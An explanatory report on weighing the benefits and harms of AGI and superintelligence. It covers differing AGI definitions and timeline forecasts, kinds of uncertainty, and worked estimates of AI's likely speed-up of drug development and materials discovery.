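# Weighing the benefits and harms of AGI and superintelligence when some harms cannot be foreseen

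## What is being weighed, and how uncertain it is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI within the next decade, and some of their leaders expect it within a few years. Systems this capable might speed up progress in medicine and the search for new materials. They might also do great harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Anyone who decides how quickly to build them has to weigh the benefits against the harms, which may include some that nobody has described yet.

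People who argue about this trade-off often have different machines and different dates in mind, so the terms need fixing first.

### AGI, ASI and transformative AI

Both definitions above follow Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things on arrival, because current models already are and fall short of AGI mainly in generality.

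Their bar for ASI is far higher. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, because otherwise a large enough group could in principle build an ASI and give it the task. A system that only matches experts in every area is somewhere between AGI and ASI.

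Genewein and colleagues also warn against treating ASI as all-powerful. It would still face physical and computational limits, and they see no guarantee that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. Anyone estimating its benefits therefore cannot assume that it would solve any given problem.

The table compares DeepMind's definition of AGI with three others: the one in OpenAI's charter, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) largely adopts; the one behind the expert survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026); and the one used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

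| Who defines AGI | Whom the system must match or beat | On what work |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | The median human | Most cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
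| AI Futures Project | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts about AI by decades. Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when labour would be fully automated.

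Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it has the abilities that would make it AGI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found that researchers used the term loosely, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most areas of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI changes society as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Their "transformative" level is therefore weaker than the usual meaning of the term.

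All the levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Such change can be good as well as bad. For example, nobody could now remove electricity without enormous loss of life.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that even systems short of human level could bring radical change, for instance if many separate services together did most economically useful work. A laboratory might also have an AGI for years while the economy barely changes. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

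### Forecasts, scenarios and the main kinds of future

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, offered without a claim that it is the most likely one. Readers often confuse the two, especially with *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the story's writers, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which he considers valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. Even if each of a story's twenty independent steps is 90% likely, the whole story has only about a 12% chance of coming true.

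A detailed story can be checked against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, did this for *AI 2027* and estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. It also recorded misses. For example, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 in the story, but the group saw no sign of that. The group then turned the scenario into a forecast by stretching the remaining timeline to fit the observed pace. This is a legitimate use of the scenario, but stretching the timeline requires further assumptions.

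Most scenarios for advanced AI belong to one of three families, each with good and bad endings.

- In a plateau, capabilities level off near their present height or near human level; this ends well if cheap, familiar tools spread through clinics and laboratories, and badly if the same tools mostly help criminals and repressive states.
- In a gradual spread, AI keeps improving while firms and institutions absorb it over decades; this ends well if laws and workers adjust on the way, and badly if small losses of income or control pile up until nobody can reverse them.
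- In a rapid acceleration, AI systems automate AI research and capabilities leap within months or a few years; this ends well if people stay in control and decades of science arrive early, and badly if humans lose control or a small group uses the systems to seize power.

Even if AI capabilities plateaued, the world would keep changing as AI became cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They acknowledge that the trend may not last and that some work will always need the newest and most expensive models. But even if the ten-year cost were ten or a hundred times higher than estimated, ordinary firms could still afford today's best results.

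The argument that AI will spread gradually relies on historical evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms began to adopt it. But they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because software doesn't require rewiring buildings.

Rapid acceleration depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, so the growth rate can rise with capability. In real systems, such growth usually runs into shortages and flattens into an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues consider it unknown at what point this would happen to AI research.

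### How far apart the timing forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using the demanding definition in the table. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities, which is a rough method, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

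Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. In October 2026 he put it two to three years away, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

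The earliest of the three dates is for a different milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They were responding to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considered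 the same news and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

Different definitions account for part of the spread. A company could automate its own research in 2027 and still not sell a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation at five times their wages or less. But definitions do not explain all of it, because Hassabis's standard is at least as demanding in spirit as the institute's, and his date is some twenty years earlier than its median. Sarma and colleagues report that, more generally, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

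The forecasts also change quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis forecast five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts just as quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027.

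Recent experience favours the people who predict earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had overestimated it slightly. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

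Still, 18 months of benchmark scores are weak evidence for a claim about the 2040s, and nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because none of the forecast dates has passed. Planners have good reason to take a 2028 arrival seriously while still treating 2050 as possible.

### Four levels of ignorance

A standard way to compare options is by expected value. List the outcomes an option could have, give each a probability *p* and a value *v*, and add up the products:

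expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

How much of this sum a decision-maker can fill in depends on the kind of ignorance they face. For example, a couple might be thinking of buying a house beside a river.

If engineers have measured the river for centuries and conditions have stayed stable, the couple may know that it floods the house one year in a hundred. A flood would cost them $50,000, so the expected loss is $500 a year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Economists call this risk. The couple can compare the expected annual loss with an insurance premium and decide.

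If nobody had ever measured the river, the couple would still know what could happen and what it would cost, but they would have no basis for estimating the probability. It might be one in a thousand or one in twenty, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $50 to $2,500 a year. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that such cases differ in kind from risk, and he reserved the word "uncertainty" for them.

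Under deep uncertainty, which is worse still, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. One hydrologist extrapolates from old floods in the valley, while another thinks new building upstream has made those floods irrelevant. One of the buyers would accept a good deal of danger for the view, and the other would accept none. Better measurements might eventually settle the hydrologists' disagreement, but they would not settle the buyers'.

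In all these cases the couple at least have the right list of outcomes. Now suppose they are buying in 1950, and the house stands on rock that gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects in cellars and causes lung cancer. Hardly anyone at the time thought of radon as a danger in homes, so the couple leave it out of their calculation and cannot tell that anything is missing. Decision-makers are in a state of unawareness when their list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The couple could formally complete the list by adding "something else is wrong with the house", but they would not know how much weight to give that entry or what to inspect. Formal theories of unawareness try to handle this difficulty.

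Decisions about advanced AI involve all four. A developer can measure how often a model fails on a fixed set of tests, and the chance of failure in real use is close to ordinary risk as long as that use resembles the tests. The chance that a first attempt to automate AI research runs out of control is closer to Knight's case, because there are no earlier attempts to count. Timing is deeply uncertain, both because forecasters disagree on which trends to extrapolate and on the resulting dates, and because people weigh early cures against lost jobs or lost control very differently.

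Whether unawareness matters much in practice is more contested. In December 2026, after US agencies and large technology firms had warned about recent advances in code-breaking, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that AI will gain capabilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone who offers a closed list of what it will do starts from a bad premise. This is one commentator's judgement, but it fits the radon case, where people noticed that the danger was missing from their list only after living with it.

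### The decision

Governments and developers choose how fast to proceed and with what safeguards. A developer decides when to start the next large training run, what tests a model must pass, and who gets access to it. A government decides what to require of developers, what to forbid, and what to fund. Both face these choices again with each new generation of models.

How fast to develop AI is still an open choice. Mowshowitz describes two moves from late 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a second essay on pacing frontier development, with a five-part proposal for legislation. OpenAI released figures showing how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time, and suggested that such a measure could help pace the field.

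The AI Futures Project states that its forecast dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of 2027 therefore assumes a choice to go at full speed, and a government that treats the date as fixed overlooks that its own decisions could change it. Sarma and colleagues argue that a 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official unless the forecaster adds how a given policy would change that chance. They also point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

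Each combination of safeguards and pace of development needs its own estimate of benefits and harms. Slower development gives people more time to find and fix dangers, but it also delays any cures the technology would bring for patients who are ill now.

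## Estimating the benefits in medicine

The harm a delay does to patients depends on how much sooner AI would otherwise have brought them treatments. A well-known optimistic estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. He predicted that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. Parts of this prediction can be checked, and the same methods give a rough estimate for a single disease.

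### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

The 5 to 10 years begin when what Amodei calls "powerful AI" exists, which is a much higher standard than AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct experiments through laboratory robots or human staff. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

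Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things. CRISPR, for example, lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

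At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would produce the 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because factors other than intelligence also limit progress. Cells and animals take time to grow, and experiments often have to be run one after another. Data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits change slowly, and the laws of physics cannot be changed.

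He offers specific predictions, while warning that he used no rigorous method and will probably be wrong on details.

| Prediction | Amodei's grounds | Amodei's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases | Last century's progress, and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt | Poverty may keep treatments from some regions |
| At least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths | Death rates already fall about 2% a year | Some rare cancers may persist |
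| Prevention or cure of most genetic disease | Embryo screening and safer gene editing | Diseases that affect cells all over the body may be the last to go |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Better measurement could reveal the cause | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Cures for most mental illness | New drugs, brain measurement and behavioural therapy | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
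| A human lifespan of about 150 years | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century | Nobody may be able to confirm it within 5 to 10 years |

The cancer prediction doesn't quite follow from the evidence given for it. If death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100. A 95% fall would take 148 years, so AI would have to do more than compress one century of progress. The lifespan prediction has even weaker support. As Amodei acknowledges, most of last century's gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths, mainly of children, and slowing ageing is a different biological problem.

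He has since repeated the overall claim. At a public discussion in January 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he stood by his forecast that Nobel-level AI would arrive in about 2026 or 2027. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had said that, with fast AI progress, his list might come true in 7 to 12 years, so both statements point to roughly 2031–2036.

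Amodei's view of regulation has changed more. In 2024 he complained about bureaucracy but expected regulators to approve very effective drugs quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a typical drug takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval system, and that AI will "jam or overload" that system unless governments reform it. His forecast therefore depends partly on decisions that AI developers do not control. It also depends on the pace of AI, which he now wants the industry to slow.

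### Estimating the benefit for one disease

An estimate starts with the burden of the disease, which health economists measure in healthy years of life lost. About 5 million people worldwide have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 2025). Suppose, for illustration, that each patient loses 0.4 healthy years per year, or 2 million in total. A drug that reached half the patients and prevented a quarter of their loss would save 250,000 healthy years annually.

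The next step is to split drug development into stages and identify what takes up the time in each. Some of the time is spent thinking, which AI might do much faster. The rest is spent waiting for cells, animals or patients to respond.

| Stage | Thinking | Waiting | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule to act on it | Making molecules and testing them in cells | |
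| Animal tests | Choosing doses and interpreting results | Months of dosing and observation | |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | Planning | Watching for side effects | 50% |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit | Planning and analysis | Recruiting and following patients | 30% |
| Phase 3: large comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | Planning and analysis | Recruiting and following many more patients, often for a year or longer | 60% |
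| Regulatory review | Reading and questioning the evidence | Officials' schedules | 90% |

The percentages are round figures close to the industry's success rates in the 2010s. Multiplying them gives 8.1%, so about one in twelve drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

If AI speeds up only some of the stages, the speed-up of the whole process is:

S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. The remaining share, 1−*p*, takes as long as before. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

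Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, gives the typical time to develop a drug as 10 to 15 years. The midpoint is 12.5 years. If the approval pipeline takes 7.5 of them, the midpoint of Amodei's range, 5 years remain for discovery and animal tests, or 40% of the total. Speeding up that 40% tenfold gives:

S = 1/(0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1/0.64 = 1.56

The drug now takes 8 years to develop instead of 12.5. Making the early stages instantaneous would save only six more months. The other 7.5 years would remain, so larger gains require faster trials.

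| What AI changes | Early stages (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Early stages ten times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.56 |
| Early stages instantaneous | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.67 |
| Early stages ten times faster, trials and review twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 2.9 |
| Early stages ten times faster, trials and review in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.3 |

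Only the last row comes near Amodei's tenfold acceleration. He assumes something like that row when he suggests that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. His argument about talented researchers supports the 0.5 in that row, but the 1 needs separate support.

The formula describes how long one drug takes but does not limit how many can be in development at once. If AI produced ten times as many equally good candidates, and hospitals could test them all, about ten times as many drugs would eventually arrive each year. With trials at their present speed, though, the first of them would still take 8 years, so most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years would pass before patients saw much difference.

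AI could help more by finding better drug candidates than by finding candidates faster. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 30% to 60%, and nothing else changed, a candidate's chance of approval would double from 8.1% to 16.2%.

In the lung-disease example, suppose a comparable drug would arrive from elsewhere after 22.5 years anyway, so this one's benefits count only until then. Without AI, the candidate has an 8.1% chance of providing 10 years of benefit, worth about 203,000 healthy years on average. Getting it to patients 4.5 years sooner adds 91,000. Doubling its chance of success without speeding it up adds 203,000. Doing both adds 385,000, which is more than the two separate gains combined, because the extra 4.5 years of benefit also become twice as likely.

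These results depend heavily on the assumptions, so a planner should run the calculation with low and high values for each assumption. The comparison with a world without AI matters most, because only the difference between the two counts as a benefit of AI.

An OpenAI paper on AI and biomedicine describes "Eroom's law", the finding by Scannell and colleagues that drug research has become steadily less productive. Over the same period, laboratory tools such as gene sequencing became vastly cheaper. Cheaper and faster tools therefore don't guarantee more drugs, especially if scientists use them to produce more candidates that fail in patients.

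### What clinical trials have found

AI-discovered drugs have done well in early trials, but there is little evidence yet from phase 2, where most drugs fail. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of companies that specialise in AI drug discovery. About 80–90% of the companies' molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry average. About 40% passed phase 2, which is close to the average, though the sample was small. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet better than other methods at choosing which biological process to target.

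If candidates passed phases 1 and 2 at these rates (taking 85% for phase 1) and later stages at the industry's usual rates, about 18% would reach the market instead of 8%. This assumes that the drugs do as well as others in phase 3, but sometimes a high pass rate early on only moves failures to a later and more expensive stage.

The most notable trial tested rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* explains that AI identified both the drug and its target, a protein called TNIK. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.

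The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group, according to MedPath's *AI Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results*. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally only declines. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could shift the average considerably. The trial also tested three dosing schedules, and the best result of three tends to be partly luck.

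Nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, faced a much stricter test in a phase 3 trial, which enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries and followed them for 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). The drug significantly slowed the disease, but patients on the higher dose still lost about 115 millilitres of lung capacity. If rentosertib really restores lung function, it is much better than nerandomilast, which succeeded in phase 3. More likely, a larger trial of rentosertib would find a smaller effect.

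Like rentosertib, an unrelated drug called taladegib has looked good in a small trial. It seemed to improve outcomes after 12 weeks among 41 patients, according to MIMS's *Hedgehog pathway inhibitor looks good for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025).

The clearest gain so far is in speed before trials begin. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives its average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate as 13 months, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Saving 17 to 35 months would make a 12.5-year process 1.13 to 1.30 times as fast overall. When the trial results came out, the company also said that no drug discovered using AI had yet made it through clinical testing, so there was no record from which to calculate how often such drugs succeed in phase 3.

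### The disputed enzyme discovery

Amodei's argument rests more on new biological tools than on individual drugs, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that might become such a tool. Its researchers had asked Claude, the company's AI model, to search a huge DNA database for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that some 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

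Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said the group had found the pattern more than a year earlier but had not yet published it. They had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

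Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used the group's work, and Mestre accepts that he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior experts in the field.

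The dispute affects how much credit AI should get for speeding up the research. If Claude found the pattern independently, it did weeks or months of searching in less than a day. But the Copenhagen group already had the finding, so science gained at most the time until that group would have published. And if information from the group's work reached Claude, the episode is weak evidence of what AI can discover alone.

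The medical benefit is still distant. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and the research has not been peer reviewed. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and the brain at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Anthropic's scientists now have to do that work in the laboratory.

### Whether trials can go faster

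The main objection to a tenfold acceleration is that experiments, trials and regulators set the pace of medicine. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made part of this case in the discussion that Digital Watch recorded. He said AI can advance quickly in coding and mathematics partly because the answers are easy to check, whereas a prediction about a chemical compound may take a slow experiment to check. People who expect faster progress have several replies.

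One option is to run many trials in parallel. A hundred trials the size of the nerandomilast study would need 117,700 patients, or about one in every 42 people with the disease. That might be possible, although researchers had to recruit in 36 countries to fill a single trial. For rare diseases there would not be enough patients. Running trials in parallel also produces more results at once, but each trial still takes just as long.

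Drugs that work better would shorten trials themselves. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because researchers must measure small benefits, such as the few extra months that an average cancer drug provides. Statistics support him. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common approximation of the number of patients in each group is:

n = 16/d²

Here *d* is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients (the standard deviation). A trial needs 400 patients per group to detect an effect of 0.2 and 100 to detect an effect of 0.4, so if AI doubled the effect of a typical drug, trials could be a quarter of the size.

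Safety is harder to establish with so few people. Researchers need to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. Harm that appears only after years of use will not show up in a short trial of any size. Amodei's best example of speed is the COVID vaccines, which received approval in nine months, but those trials had tens of thousands of volunteers, and infections were common during the pandemic. Researchers running an Alzheimer's prevention trial would have to wait much longer for enough people to fall ill.

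Choosing better targets would mainly reduce failures. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because the process they act on turns out not to drive the disease. Judging by the lung-disease calculation, AI could add most by improving the choice of targets. But the 40% success rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found in phase 2 does not yet show that AI has improved that choice.

Researchers can also save time by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, they can measure tumour size after three months instead of waiting years to see who survives. Amodei considers such measurements particularly important for ageing and brain disease, where the real outcomes take longest.

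A drug can improve a surrogate measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. AI could search for better surrogates, but confirming one requires data on how patients eventually fared. People would therefore still have to wait a long time for such data on the first treatments for ageing, or risk using them without it.

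Simulation could replace some experiments. Amodei suggests that AI might predict how the body will absorb a drug, which doses are toxic, and how a patient would have fared without treatment. This last prediction would allow a "synthetic control arm", in which a model's predictions or past patients' records replace some of the placebo group. Researchers would recruit fewer people but would still have to follow the treated patients for as long as before. Amodei expects the most from entirely new kinds of drugs, but simulations are likely to be least reliable for these because the models have the least data on them.

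Given these replies, it is reasonable to hope for trials and review twice as fast for many diseases, as in the fourth row of the speed-up table. One-year approval seems plausible for drugs with large, quick effects, but much less so for drugs that people would take for decades to prevent illness.

### Signs of an inflated estimate

Inflated estimates often treat a speedup in one task as a speedup in medicine as a whole. Buntz reports Anthropic's statement that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for writing clinical study documents from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes. That is about 10,000 times faster in calendar time, but saving ten weeks shortens a 12.5-year process by only about 1.5%. A company that repeated the step for several trials would save more time, but the whole process would still be nowhere near 10,000 times faster.

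Another warning sign is a measure of success that comes long before any benefit to patients. According to the same announcement, Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for humans. Test scores, new molecules and promising DNA patterns are useful early evidence, but estimating the benefits requires knowing how often they lead to healthier people.

Some estimates also count progress that was already under way as a benefit of AI. Deaths from heart disease had fallen by more than half before powerful AI existed, as Amodei notes, and cancer death rates have been dropping for decades. Anyone who attributes every future improvement to AI will include the continuation of these trends in its benefits.

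Biologists may also lack full access to the strongest model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic blocked protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, because the same skill could help someone build a biological weapon. Scientists who cannot use a capability, or who must wait for special access to it, will produce fewer treatments than an estimate based on the unrestricted model would predict.

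Finally, many of the most impressive figures come from companies that profit when people believe them. R&D World reports that Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock in April 2026 for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that builds AI tools for drug development. Results that outsiders have checked deserve more weight, though a financial interest does not make a company's results wrong. In the protein work, for example, two external laboratories tested the molecules Claude designed, while the figures for how quickly it analysed laboratory samples came from Anthropic alone.

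## Estimating the benefits in new materials

A new battery material needs no trials in patients, so AI might bring benefits sooner in materials than in medicine. Researchers already use AI to propose millions of new crystals. But somebody then has to make each crystal, check its structure, find a use for it, manufacture it and sell it. Most published evidence covers only the first few of these steps.

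### From prediction to product

Researchers first calculate whether a proposed compound would be stable. They usually rely on density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of working out the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics. A low energy isn't enough, because the compound might still break down into a mixture of other compounds with even less energy. The standard measure is therefore a comparison:

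energy above the convex hull = energy of the compound − energy of the best competing mixture

Both energies are per atom, and the mixture must contain the same elements in the same proportions as the proposed compound. Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy, and two known compounds, A₃B and AB₃, have energies of −0.30 and −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A mixture with half its atoms in each compound contains equal amounts of A and B and averages −0.35 eV. A proposed compound AB with an energy of −0.30 eV is then 0.05 eV above the hull. It could form from the pure elements, but it would release energy by splitting into the other two compounds. At −0.37 eV, it would be more stable than the mixture and become part of the hull. The name "hull" comes from a graph of energy against composition, where the stable compounds are the corners of a string pulled tight beneath the points.

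The measure is only a guide to what chemists can make. Diamond is slightly above the hull, because graphite has less energy, yet diamonds last. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) gives another example, a form of hafnium oxide that has a useful, switchable electric polarisation and about 0.05 eV per atom more energy than the most stable form. A compound on the hull may also never form, because the calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero and chemists work with hot furnaces.

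The table follows a batch of predictions through the remaining steps. All the pass rates are invented.

| Step | Invented pass rate | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted structures | | 2,000,000 |
| Stay on the hull when compared with one another | 20% | 400,000 |
| Differ from known compounds and use practical elements | 10% | 40,000 |
| Have a promising calculated property | 1% | 400 |
| Form in the laboratory | 30% | 120 |
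| Turn out to have the predicted structure | 50% | 60 |
| Outperform existing materials when measured | 10% | 6 |
| Work at factory scale and at an acceptable cost | 20% | 1.2 |
| Win customers | 50% | 0.6 |

On average, two million predictions lead to less than one product. That may still be worthwhile, since computers reject all but 400 candidates with little effort, and one excellent battery material could be worth more than a hundred minor ones. But more predictions alone would add little. Ten times as many would leave 4,000 candidates, and if chemists can test only 400, the extra ones would only give them a better choice of what to test. Doubling the pass rate at any later stage would double the number of products.

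The last steps can also take years. John Goodenough's group reported lithium cobalt oxide as a battery electrode in 1980, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Discovering the material instantly would not have shortened those 11 years, just as faster drug discovery does not shorten trials. Existing products also improve in the meantime. If today's battery gets 5% better each year, a replacement that arrives in ten years has to be 63% better than today's battery to match the improved version.

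### GNoME's predicted crystals

The best-known set of predictions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). GNoME generated candidate structures, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. DFT calculations then checked the most promising candidates, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of candidates that passed the DFT check rose from under 6% to over 80%.

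GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. Only 381,000 of them, or about 17%, remained stable when also compared with one another. Researchers had previously identified about 48,000 stable crystals. In DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), Merchant and Cubuk wrote of 380,000 "stable materials that could power future technologies".

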